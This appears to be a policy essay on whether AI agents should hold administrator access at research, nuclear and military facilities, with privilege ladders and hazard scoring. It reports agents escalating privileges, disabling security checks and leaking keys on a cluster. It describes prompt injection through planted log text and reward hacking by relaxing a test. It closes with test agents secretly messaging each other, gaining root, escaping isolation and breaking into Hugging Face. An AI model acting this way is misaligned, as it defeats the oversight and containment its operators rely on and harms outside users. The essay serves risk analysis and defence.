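# Giving AI Agents Administrative Control of Critical Scientific and Military Systems

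## The decision, the systems and the access at stake

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Research laboratories already use agents to search records, write analysis code, run jobs on supercomputers and, at some instruments, move motors and collect measurements. System administrators at these laboratories install software, repair failed machines and manage everyone else's accounts. An agent can do that work only if somebody gives it an administrator's account. At a supercomputer centre, a particle accelerator, a nuclear site, an automated laboratory or a military network, a director or commander has to decide whether to allow this and answer for the result.

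In an invented example, a university runs a research cluster of 2,000 computers, some of which fail every day. The operations team proposes an AI agent that would diagnose each failure, restart or reinstall the machine, and return it to service. The agent would take about 400 privileged actions a day, or 146,000 a year, at all hours, and the team asks the director for one account that can perform all of them. The director can refuse, agree, or offer narrower access. The decision depends on what the account could reach if the agent made a bad mistake or somebody else gained control of it.

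### Agents, privilege and physical authority

A chatbot returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an agent breaks a goal into steps, runs several processes at once, corrects errors as it goes, and can call online tools or write code that operates robots. Engineers also use the word more loosely. *Agents and the Genesis Mission*, a slide deck from Argonne National Laboratory, defines an agent as a persistent process that acts on behalf of a user or system, which includes programs that follow simple fixed rules. The difference matters greatly to a director because staff can read a fixed rule in advance and know what it will do, while a language model picks its next action partly from whatever text it has just read, some of which may come from strangers.

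Giving an AI agent administrative control creates a risk of prompt injection, in which someone places text where the agent will read it and the agent obeys it as an instruction. Another risk is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Either could lead an agent to harm the facility through a valid account, without anyone stealing a password.

Privilege is what an account may read, change or command on a system. An ordinary user of a shared computer can usually change their own files and run their own programs, and the operating system refuses most other requests. Administrator access, called root access on Linux and similar systems, lets an account change nearly anything on the computer, including accounts, permissions and logs. An administrator who can edit the logs can also erase the traces of a mistake, so logs kept only on that computer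 are weak evidence of what the administrator did.

Authority over physical equipment is different from administrator access to a computer. Magnets, motors and valves are run by a control system, the software and hardware that read and command them. Many accelerators use one called EPICS (the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System), in which each reading or setting has a name, and a program can change, say, the current in a magnet by writing a new value to the right name. An account may have permission to write that value without having administrator rights on any computer. Conversely, the facility's rules may not authorize the administrator of the control computers to run the beam, but those rules offer little protection, because someone who can rewrite the control software or its permissions can usually make it issue commands. A director would do well to treat administrator access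 to control computers as physical authority too, unless an interlock prevents dangerous actions. An interlock is a mechanism, separate from the operator, that blocks or stops a dangerous action. For example, a switch may cut the beam when someone opens a shielded door.

Physical actions are also harder to undo than digital ones, since staff can often restore a deleted file from a backup. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software plans experiments and instruments carry them out. Human supervisors have a stop control that cancels whatever the agent is doing, but it does not interrupt a sample injection once the instrument has taken over.

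The same laboratory illustrates an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions and commands within which an agent may act. Once a person has approved a campaign of measurements, the agent may submit registered samples, analyse the results and remeasure the failures. It cannot approve the campaign itself, exceed the injection budget, delete records or alter the history of its own actions. An operating envelope is one way to apply least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The limits amount to containment if something outside the agent enforces them, but not if the agent is merely instructed to behave well.

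The director will want evidence as well as limits. An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Test results usually supply part of that evidence, but tests of language models have an unusual weakness. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness.

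### Running on a machine, using it and administering it

"AI on a supercomputer" can mean three things, and the privileges involved are far apart.

In the first case, the model only runs on the system, as OpenAI's models do on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The supercomputer does the computation, the model produces text, and people read it. A model used this way doesn't need its own account or the ability to change anything on its host.

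In the second, an agent uses the machine as an ordinary researcher would. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that prepare and submit scientific workflows, with every action tied to a user's identity. The agents may edit files in that user's workflow and data directories without asking, but they need the user's approval to write anywhere else in the home directory or to submit any workflow. The home-directory rule matters because an agent that changed its own configuration without approval could alter the permissions that constrain it. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of the data from a particle-physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, proposes similar limits. An agent could read widely and request approved processing, but could not approve a calibration, change access policy or delete managed data.

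The agent on the hypothetical cluster belongs to the third arrangement. It administers the machine, so it could change every user's account, permissions and files.

A facility can move from the second arrangement to the third by accident. An agent that works under a person's identity may inherit that person's privileges, so an administrator who starts a coding assistant from a root session gives it root access, perhaps without anyone having decided to. Approval prompts do not change this, because they limit the agent's autonomy rather than its privileges. In the *PegasusAI Studio* deployment, the agent can be set to only propose actions, to act but ask first about riskier steps, or to act without confirmation. A fully autonomous agent with a user's account can spoil one person's project, while one careless approval can affect the whole machine if the agent has root access, even when it asks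 before each command.

### What each kind of facility stands to lose

Critical scientific infrastructure means research facilities whose failure or misuse could injure people, destroy costly equipment or data, or damage national security. The losses described here are plausible worst cases, inferred largely from what each kind of facility holds and what its machinery can do.

On supercomputers, the main risk is to stored information, because an administrator can copy, alter or delete much of what thousands of researchers keep there. An alteration to a shared dataset or a widely used program is harder to notice than a deletion, and could go undetected for months while other people build on the results. At laboratories that serve the nuclear weapons programme, the files at risk include weapons data. Some machines will also hold AI models on which other work relies. The Department of Energy's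 *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* sets out plans to host large reasoning models for scientists across the laboratories, and an administrator of the host machines might be able to copy or tamper with those models.

**Accelerators and light sources.** An accelerator steers a beam of particles with magnets. A light source is an accelerator whose electrons give off X-rays for experiments at stations called beamlines. A misdirected beam can damage the machine. In the worst case, a failed safety system could expose a person to radiation. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) gives two examples of more ordinary harm at the beamline. An agent could drive a motor beyond its safe limits, or it could damage a unique sample environment, the apparatus that holds a specimen at the conditions under study. The paper argues that in either case liability would extend beyond the operator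 to the framework that certified the agent's logic.

At a nuclear facility, the worst loss is a release of radioactive material that injures workers or neighbours. Theft of nuclear material is nearly as serious, and an administrator could make it easier by falsifying the records that track the material. Administrator access can mean access to a site's document server or to the network that carries reactor controls, so the risk depends heavily on which computers are involved.

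**Automated laboratories.** Most mistakes would waste samples or break an instrument. A severe failure would be a laboratory making something toxic, explosive or infectious, by accident or because someone directed it to. In a commentary on federal science policy, the Institute for Law & AI singles out biotechnology as a field that needs updated oversight of dual-use research (research that can be used for harm as well as good) because of the combination of automated laboratories, large datasets and AI.

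A compromised administrator of a military network could expose plans and sources, cut communications during a crisis, or corrupt the information commanders act on. People could die as a result, even if the network controls no weapons.

The boundaries between these categories are weakening. The Department of Energy's platform is meant to connect supercomputers with experimental and production facilities, so an account on a computer that controls no physical equipment today may be one connection away from such equipment.

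### How far deployment has gone

That platform belongs to the Genesis Mission, the United States government's programme to speed up research with AI. President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed on 24 November 2025, put the Department of Energy in charge and called for AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research workflows. The order also required a review of robotic laboratories that can run AI-directed experiments, and procedures for vetting people who seek access. It contains no rule on the privileges an agent may hold.

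A year later, the programme has 297 research projects across 369 institutions and a first supercomputer, Lux, in service, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, Prometheus, is to apply AI to nuclear plants from design and licensing through to operations, though "operations" could cover anything from maintenance schedules to reactor controls. The stated aim of another project, MOAT-Core, goes further. It is a shared system that would design particle accelerators and run them autonomously, and is included in the Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the Department's current name for AI). On the same day in October, *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation*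 (2026) added four projects on autonomous scientific operations. These announcements describe what the projects are meant to do, and some may fall short.

Darío Gil, the Department's Under Secretary for Science, directs the mission, which officially aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. In a November 2026 interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he described its ambition as an "Internet of Science". Gil thinks that money limits the mission's scale and that preparing datasets for AI still needs a huge effort, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reported that, as of 3 December, the Department was already deploying agents across its national laboratories and working towards a broader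 network.

Neither the founding order nor the infrastructure team's plan specifies what those agents may change. The plan describes running hundreds of agents at once on long scientific tasks, and working in open, restricted and classified environments, but does not state what privileges the agents would have in any of them. The documents therefore neither confirm nor rule out giving an agent an administrator's account at a national laboratory.

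Agents have carried out experimental procedures at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on deployments at the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's X-ray light source, where agents have worked on instrument control at two X-ray microscopes, searches of logbooks and technical documents, and data analysis. The paper recommends giving an agent a few high-level tools, such as one that acquires an image at a given place, rather than separate commands for motors, shutters and detectors. It also recommends that physical safety never depend on the agent. The tools or the control system must enforce the limits, and a human operator must be able to override the agent immediately. Such tools give an agent limited, approved control over equipment without root access to any system. But the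 paper also discusses extending the approach to network and Linux operations, which are system administrators' work.

### Where officials, scientists and security agencies differ

Many of the people who fund and run these facilities want agents to do more. According to Route Fifty's *US tech official calls for ‘transformational’ use of AI in scientific discovery* (2026), Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, said that deploying agents across workflows would make science more efficient, and that this matters because science underpins every technology the government hopes to develop. Du and colleagues argue that laboratory instruments have become more capable, and that scientists spend a growing share of their attention on setup, calibration, monitoring and recovery from familiar faults. An agent that took over those bounded tasks, they say, would leave scientists more time for judgement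 about the science.

Security agencies start instead with what an attacker or a faulty agent could do with the access. The cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have advised against giving agents broad access. An agency that recommends a narrow account does not have to work within that limit itself, as the staff who repair a computing cluster at night do. Similarly, a programme office that gains from faster research may not bear the full loss if an agent exposes classified data.

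The two sides are closer than their public statements suggest. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) quote Gil promising to act "with an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable", but they also carry cautious recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents, and a security agency could accept most of these. The meeting recommended using the smallest level of autonomy that delivers the scientific value, and raising it only when records, evaluation and experience support the change. It sorted work into four levels. The lowest level includes literature searches and coding help, which need little more than logging, a spending cap and a list of permitted tools. The highest covers instruments, scarce resources and regulated or physical systems, and its minimum controls include a fixed protocol, least privilege, monitoring independent of the agent, and a kill switch.

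The harder disagreement is about administrators' work. Least privilege is easy to apply to an agent that takes images at a beamline, because the task is narrow. An agent that has to repair any fault on any of 2,000 machines seems to need wide access, and an operations team can fairly say that without it the agent will keep stopping to ask for help. There is also no settled view of how much evidence should be required before an agent gets such access. Reichel reports that participants at a workshop on agents for accelerators and similar facilities were still working out what safe autonomy would look like in their own fields and what evidence would convince their colleagues that agents work.

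## How much access the work needs and what it gains

An administrator's account combines many kinds of access, and most tasks need only some of them. A director can separate them into six levels, each letting the agent change more than the one below.

| Rung | What becomes possible | What becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Searching logs, spotting faults, answering operators' questions | The agent may leak what it reads or mislead staff with a wrong diagnosis |
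| Propose an action for a person to run | Drafting commands, scripts and repair plans | A hurried person may run a bad proposal |
| Run pre-approved procedures with bounded settings | Routine restarts, calibrations and measurements at any hour | The agent may run a sound procedure at the wrong time, on the wrong machine or too often |
| Write freely within an operating envelope | Experiments and repairs that nobody has scripted | Commands that are each within limits may do harm in combination, or the limits may be wrong |
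| Administer the computers | Changing accounts, permissions, shared software and logs | One mistake can reach every user, and the agent can remove its own limits |
| Change the safety systems | Adjusting or bypassing interlocks, alarms and shut-offs | Nothing may remain to stop a dangerous command |

The ladder describes what the agent can change, which is separate from how often a person checks its work.

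Developers have built agents for both ends of this range. *REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) describes a read-only assistant that drafts reports on a supercomputer's operations from monitoring data, job records and incident notes. It qualifies or withholds claims that the records do not support. The researchers tested it on 68 queries against a stored copy of the records, so it could not have disturbed a running machine. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes agents that do administrators' work, tightening an operating system's security by running commands and editing configuration files directly. Two other agents review each repair for quality and side effects, but they are also language models and may miss the same things. Neither system touches interlocks, and agents have little reason to, because staff rarely have to bypass one for maintenance and doing it faster gains almost nothing.

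### The Advanced Light Source experiment

The fullest account of an agent operating a large machine comes from the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, whose electron ring supplies X-rays to more than 40 beamlines. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026) connected a language-model agent to the ring's control system and gave it a measurement to run. Physicists need this kind of measurement so rarely that no one has written a standard program for it.

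The measurement concerned insertion devices, which are arrays of magnets that make the electrons give off X-rays. Operators tune a device by changing the gap between its magnets, which also affects the electron beam. In a few sentences of plain English, the user asked the agent to find each device's largest and smallest gap over the past three days, then move the device from one extreme to the other and back, sampling the range at 30 points. At each point, the agent had to wait five seconds and measure the height of the beam five times. The aim was to check for hysteresis, in which the beam size at a given gap depends on whether the gap was opening or closing.

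The agent first restates such a request as a structured task and selects the relevant tools. It then writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before it uses any tool. An operator can read, edit or reject the plan before anything moves. In this case the agent converted "last three days" into dates, looked up the names of the relevant settings and readings, and fetched the old gap values from an archive. The control system has more than 230,000 named values, and the agent searched an index of about 10,000 important ones. It then wrote and ran three Python programs. One computed the range of gaps, another moved the devices and recorded the beam size, and the last drew the plot.

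These programs ran in containers, which are isolated environments that can block a program from writing anything outside them. By default, the programs could only read. Any program that would change an accelerator setting first needed an operator's approval, and the usual limits on what an operator may do through EPICS still applied. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the underlying software framework, which lets each facility choose whether to require approval. The Advanced Light Source required it for every write. The agent still composed its own commands, as an agent with free write access would. The task did not require an administrator's account on any computer.

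The measurement showed no significant hysteresis. Preparing it took a few minutes, whereas an expert would typically have spent several hours writing and debugging scripts. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues describe the saving as two orders of magnitude, but that applies only to preparation. The measurement itself still takes about an hour, so if an expert needs four hours to prepare, the whole job shrinks from five hours to a little over one. The expert's preparation time is also an estimate of how long such work usually takes, and the *Osprey* paper puts it at "a couple of hours" for the same task. By that estimate, an agent that took three minutes would prepare the measurement about 40 times faster.

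The study reports one task in detail. It gives no success rate over repeated runs, no count of the plans that operators rejected, no timed comparison between the agent and human experts, and no trial with faulty sensors or planted instructions. The agent never wrote to the accelerator without approval. The study provides good evidence that an agent can write a working control program for a real accelerator, but very little evidence about how often such a program would be wrong, which a director would need to know before removing the approval step.

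Two later projects from the same laboratory give agents more freedom in different ways. *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (Hellert, 2026) describes an agent that writes procedures for bringing a new accelerator into operation, tests them and improves them based on the results. The agent works only in simulation, so it can try anything without risking the machine, and physicists can inspect a promising procedure before anyone uses it. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent closer to the equipment. The agent was being tested at one beamline as of June 2026, and it can run anything from a single motor movement to an autonomous scan. It can also rewrite parts of the running control interface when beamline staff ask it to. Rewriting the interface should require separate approval, because a faulty change to a display could mislead the people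 who supervise the agent.

### Narrower access at other facilities

The Advanced Photon Source at Argonne uses the same Osprey software on its accelerator but lets agents do less with it. Most of the work that Du and colleagues describe there consists of reading data. One agent went through two years of archived data on the beam position monitors, counted how often each had dropped out, and identified the worst ones for repair. But even diagnosis can require giving an agent a small, harmless power to act. To investigate an unwanted 60 Hz motion in the beam, an agent first had to trigger a recording, because the necessary data change too fast to archive continuously. It found one magnet power supply with a much stronger 60 Hz signal than its peers, and staff plan to inspect it.

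Agents at the Advanced Photon Source also change magnet settings to measure the beam's emittance, roughly how tightly its particles keep together. They run a routine that staff had already validated. The agent chooses the configuration, starts the scan and returns the results, but it does not write the scan's logic, and technical limits restrict which settings it can change. The Berkeley agent wrote its own program because no routine existed. A facility that allows only validated routines loses some of that flexibility, but people have tested what the agent runs.

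Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, propose starting with even less access at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. ALICE is a large experiment on colliding nuclei, and FIT is the component that signals to the rest of the detector that a collision has happened. ALICE cannot collect physics data without FIT, so a fast repair is worth most there, yet the proposed design is one of the most cautious. In the first pilot, the assistant would read alarms, sensor values and manuals on a network with no internet connection, and advise the operator on duty. Later it could offer "Quick Commands", which are pre-approved procedures with bounded settings, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. The operator would have to confirm each command, and separate software would block it if the detector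 were in the wrong state. The team plans to measure how quickly operators diagnose faults with and without the assistant, how often they intervene by hand, and how far they trust its advice. The proposal has no results yet.

Engineers also rank facilities by their level of autonomy. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) defines a scale from Level 0, where operators set everything by hand, to Level 5, where routine operation needs no operator. Level 4 automates all the major procedures under human supervision. The paper's September 2025 survey of accelerator laboratories drew 29 responses. About a third of the accelerators were at Level 1, where software assists operators but automates nothing, and only CERN's Large Hadron Collider was at Level 4. Respondents expected almost 60% of the accelerators to reach Level 4 within about ten years,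 but none thought Level 5 realistic by then. The ratings are rough, since two people independently rated each of two accelerators and differed by one level in four of six comparisons.

62% of respondents said algorithms that tune the machine automatically would drive the next step, and 45% said software that runs fixed sequences would. Very few named language models. Attitudes may have changed since, but the answers suggest that a facility can automate much of its work with conventional software that staff can inspect in advance.

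*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* proposes a similar scale for experiments at shared facilities. At Level 3, an agent chooses which features of a sample to measure, within stated conditions. At Level 4, it plans a campaign across many samples while a person keeps a veto. The paper would require a safety case before Level 4, and a test on a simulated beamline before an agent could write to any instrument. It rejects Level 5, at which the system forms and tests hypotheses without people, as an unacceptable risk at national facilities that many groups share. Both scales measure how many decisions people hand over, so an agent could reach a high level on either without an administrator's account. A simple script running as root would score low on both but could destroy the whole system.

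### Agents on a production supercomputer

The data are better for supercomputers, because agents already use them heavily through ordinary accounts. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) covers activity on a Harvard research cluster from 7 July to 1 August 2026. The cluster has more than 1,740 machines, and 1,611 people submitted about 7.1 million jobs to it in that time. Users running coding agents were 19.5% of those observed but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of the time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. The agents kept working through nights and weekends.

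| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Time to revise and resubmit a job (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Share of jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of out-of-memory jobs resubmitted with the same memory request | 3% | 40% |
| Forced file deletions per user | 100.7 | 17.8 |
| Commands to kill a process, per user | 40.1 | 3.0 |

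Agents learned from a failed job much more reliably than people did, at least within a session, and returned to work in about half the time. They did this without administrator rights, so in research computing, much of the speed people want from agents is available on an ordinary account.

The same records also give a reason for caution about higher levels of access. Agents sometimes weakened protections that got in the way of a task. They opened files to every user, switched off security checks, retried commands with administrator privileges and widened the limits on their own activity. One server exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password. Over about three weeks, 127 API keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to services, became visible where other people might find them. Some errors were plainly accidental. In 3.5% of commands meant to delete everything in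 a folder named by a variable, the variable was empty, so the command pointed at the top of the file system instead. Such a command could wipe the machine if run from an administrator's account, unless another safeguard blocked it.

The comparison with people is imperfect because agents share their users' accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer from the chain of programs behind each command whether an agent or a person had issued it. The researchers who adopt agents may also be the busiest, which would explain part of the gap.

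### Which gains need an administrator's account

Supporters of wider access point to scarce experts, costly downtime, unstaffed nights and slow repairs. At the Advanced Light Source, different specialists know the magnets, vacuum and other subsystems, and operators often depend on them for help with unusual faults. Any interruption of the beam lasts at least 30 minutes, sometimes several hours, and affects dozens of experiments. An agent that quickly found the relevant readings and past incidents could shorten these interruptions considerably. It would need only read access, since the operator on duty could make the repair.

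Better diagnosis can save time even when people do all the physical work. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that examines a failed machine's test results, identifies the faulty part and proposes a repair for a technician to carry out. The system is a model trained on how a machine's components connect, and is not an agent. It ran for six months in more than 50 clusters and, compared with the hand-written rules Google had used before, cut downtime by 18.3% on machines with GPUs and by 16.1% on those with TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

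Proposals are less useful at night, when nobody is there to act on them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives figures from a 63-machine cluster that was training a large language model. When a run failed, the cluster's software waited about ten minutes and restarted it, with no AI involved. The median downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where this worked and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases that people handled. The longest of those 17 took 53 hours, and the long delays were due to nights and weekends. Four cases is a very small sample, and it includes only failures that a simple restart could fix, so the comparison overstates the software's advantage. Still, it shows that a facility can handle some night-time failures with a pre-approved procedure.

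Lablup's records also contain the best argument for going further. Eight of the 12 sequences of automatic restarts failed, mostly because of software or network faults that restarting cannot fix. In one sequence, the software tried 30 times in a row without success. An agent that could read the error and change something might have done better, though it would not necessarily have needed administrative access. In *ASCEND*, Liu, Herath and Petersen (2026) gave an agent only a researcher's own account. It diagnosed a fault they had planted in a job, repaired the code and resubmitted it. They supervised the agent and kept no transcripts of its work, so nobody can check how much they helped. They also built an optional checker for job requests. It rejected 29 of 30 forbidden requests and held the other for approval. But it also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests, which is a real drawback of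 narrow access that an operations team is right to weigh.

Administrative access cannot fix some failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that found hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. In Lablup's cluster, restarts once failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement.

The value of a fast repair also depends on the jobs a cluster runs. In a cluster of 2,000 machines running many small, independent jobs, one broken machine reduces capacity by 0.05%, and the repair can usually wait until morning. In a large training run, the machines work in step, so a single failure can stop all of them. Lablup's cluster ran jobs on 60 machines at a time and had only three spares, which were often busy with other work. A facility in that position could get some of the benefit of fast repairs by buying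 more spare machines, without giving an agent any access.

### Sorting the invented cluster's 400 actions

Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, a rate that would produce about ten failures a day on 2,000 machines. Lablup's machines were working unusually hard, so an ordinary research cluster might see fewer. Suppose the invented university cluster has ten failures a day, along with 25 lesser faults such as full disks and stalled programs. The operations team lists the agent's 400 daily actions and sorts them by the lowest rung that would be enough for each. All the counts below are invented.

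| Lowest rung that would be enough | Actions a day | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 230 | Reading error logs, temperatures and disk health |
| Propose an action for a person to run | 3 | Shutting down a machine so that a technician can replace a part |
| Run pre-approved procedures | 140 | Taking a machine out of service, restarting or reinstalling it, testing it, returning it to service |
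| Write freely within an operating envelope | 20 | Changing drivers or settings on one machine that is out of service |
| Administer the computers | 7 | Changing shared software, users' permissions or the system that assigns jobs to machines |
| Change the safety systems | 0 | Altering power cut-offs or overheating alarms |

More than half of the actions only read data. They count as privileged because the operating system hides some hardware records from ordinary users, but the team could copy those records to a place where the agent can read them. The 140 procedures consist of four steps for each of the 35 daily faults.

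Restarting or reinstalling a machine requires administrator rights, but the agent does not have to hold them. A small program can hold them instead and accept only requests that name a machine and an approved procedure. This would fail if the program ran whatever command the agent sent, because the agent would then effectively have root access.

The 20 less predictable repairs are harder to script. For these, the agent could have root access on the faulty machine, as long as the machine held no users' work, could not reach shared storage or the other machines, and was wiped and reinstalled before returning to service. The agent would then be able to act on only one computer, which the university can do without.

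This leaves seven actions a day, or 2,555 a year, that could affect every user. They include the most urgent repairs, since a failure of shared storage or of the job-assignment system can leave all 2,000 machines idle. But the agent could diagnose such a failure with read access, draft a repair and wake the administrator on call. Direct access would save only the administrator's response time. If the invented cluster had four such failures a year outside working hours, and the administrator took 45 minutes to respond to each, direct access would save three hours of downtime a year. The director would have to weigh that against the chance that one of the 2,555 changes goes badly wrong.

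## What can go wrong, and what has gone wrong

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance that one of those 2,555 changes goes badly wrong. But the director can find out what a bad change would destroy and how much time staff would have to stop it. Engineers call this a hazard analysis, and it should be done before the agent is given access, because an intolerable hazard is a reason to offer an account with fewer permissions.

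### Listing hazards and their causes

The list should start from possible losses, because one that starts from the agent's intended work is usually too short. Staff write down what the facility must not lose, such as a research group's only copy of its data. They then identify the commands that could cause each loss and the accounts that could issue those commands. If the agent's proposed account is one of them, the loss goes on the list, however remote it seems from the agent's job.

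Next, staff ask what could lead the agent to issue such a command. The simplest cause is that the agent attempts its assigned task and makes a mistake, as happened with the misdirected delete commands on Harvard's cluster.

An outsider may also manipulate the agent, usually by prompt injection. A repair agent constantly reads error logs, and almost any user of a shared computer can run a program that writes to a log.

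An agent can reach its goal by means that nobody intended, even when nobody interferes with it and it makes no mistake. For example, an agent told to return machines to service might switch off a test the machines keep failing. This is a form of misalignment, and developers call it reward hacking when a model does it to earn a better score.

An attacker may compromise the agent's credentials or the software it runs on. The attacker can then issue commands without going through the model, so a well-behaved model is no protection.

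Many incidents have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as the result of a chain: the agent's training and design, the conditions and inputs it met, and a flaw in what it observed, understood, decided or did. Recording the whole chain is useful because some links are much easier to change than others. For example, a university cannot retrain a commercial model, but it can restrict who writes to some of the files the model reads.

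### Scoring the invented cluster

Staff can score each hazard from 1 to 4 on four measures. Severity runs from a lost afternoon for one user to an injury or the loss of irreplaceable data. Irreversibility runs from a mistake that staff can undo within minutes to one that is permanent. Speed runs from harm that builds up over months to harm that is complete before anyone could respond. The last measure is how many systems fail together, from a single machine to the whole cluster and its backups. This measure deserves particular attention with an agent, because an agent that misreads one kind of fault may misread it in the same way on all 2,000 machines, while ten human administrators tend to make different mistakes on different days.

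The scores below are invented, like the cluster. They assume that the director grants the single account that the operations team asked for.

| Cause | Example | Severity | Irreversibility | Speed | Systems failing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent mistakes a shared storage server for a failed machine and reinstalls it | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Manipulation by an outsider | Text in a job's log leads the agent to send a group's confidential data outside the university | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
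| Goal pursued by unintended means | The agent relaxes a memory test so that faulty machines pass | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Compromised software or credentials | A thief uses the agent's account to take over every machine and the backups | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Reinstalling the storage server would wipe the files of every group that uses it. Backups would restore most of them, but not the work done since the last backup. The relaxed memory test has the lowest total, 11 out of 16, yet it could put wrong numbers into published papers for months before anyone noticed. The total hides this, so it is better to read the scores separately. A high score for speed means a person watching the agent will probably be too late to stop the harm, and a high score for irreversibility means staff have to prevent the loss because they cannot repair it. The leak of confidential data scores 4 on both.

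The speed scores can be judged against the agent's pace, which at 400 actions a day averages one action every 3.6 minutes. If an administrator needs 45 minutes to respond to a call at night, the agent would take another 12 or 13 actions in that time. It could also work much faster in a burst. At the median pace of agents on the Harvard cluster, it would run about 160 commands in the same 45 minutes.

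Narrower access reduces some hazards but not all. Suppose the agent has to send its requests to a small program that runs only approved procedures. If the agent picks the wrong machine, one user may lose a day's computing, and a thief who steals the agent's credentials can do little more damage than that with each request. But the agent could still request 2,000 reinstallations in a row, all of them permitted, so many systems could fail together unless somebody caps the number. The small program also becomes a target for attackers.

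### Permitted commands outside the assigned task

The leak in the table would be especially hard to catch because the agent's account permits every command it issues. Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, calls such an agent a "hijacked authorized agent" when something it reads during ordinary work leads it outside its assigned task.

In Li's main example, a researcher who belongs to two projects asks an agent to find out why a job in the first project failed. The job's log contains planted text that leads the agent to read files from the second project. Because the researcher is allowed to read those files, the operating system lets the agent read them too and records nothing unusual. The attacker does not need a stolen password or root access.

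Account permissions cannot reveal that the agent went beyond its task, because they define only what the account may do. A login check establishes whose account is in use, file permissions determine which files that account may open, and the scheduler's records show how much computing time it used. Even a complete log of the agent's actions does not show whether it was following the user's request or the planted text. The data may also leave by an approved route, since many agents routinely send what they read to the company that runs the model.

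The agent cannot protect itself from planted text by ignoring logs, because it needs them to diagnose the fault. An attacker can also plant text in a results file on shared storage, where it stays until a later agent opens the file, so the attacker and the victim don't have to use the machine at the same time.

Li's examples concern ordinary users' accounts. A hijacked agent with an administrator's account would be worse, because it could read every project's files. In one respect, though, a repair agent is easier to supervise than a researcher's assistant. Li asks how users could define the scope of a task when legitimate research is exploratory, but an instruction such as "Repair machine 1,412" is fairly exact, and software outside the agent could check each command against it.

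The paper describes a threat and proposes a research agenda. Li argues convincingly that a hijacking could go unnoticed, but the paper tests no particular model and does not report how often attacks succeed. TaskBound, the benchmark it proposes for measuring success rates, is still in development.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in isolated environments with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. But the agents could install software from an internal package store, and until early July many of them shared one login for it.

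In May, agents in training runs began using the package store to leave messages for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. By the end of June, agents in a hacking test had given themselves administrator rights over the store. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Two days later, an agent obtained root access to the machine that hosted its test environment, and a second agent did the same and reached the internet.

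Over the next four days, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that had already leaked onto the public internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run programs on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service. They also gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

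Unusually many agents were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, produced the report with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises.

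Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring software uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine ones, and several warnings together exposed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July without identifying whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems in a separate series of events. A day later, it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

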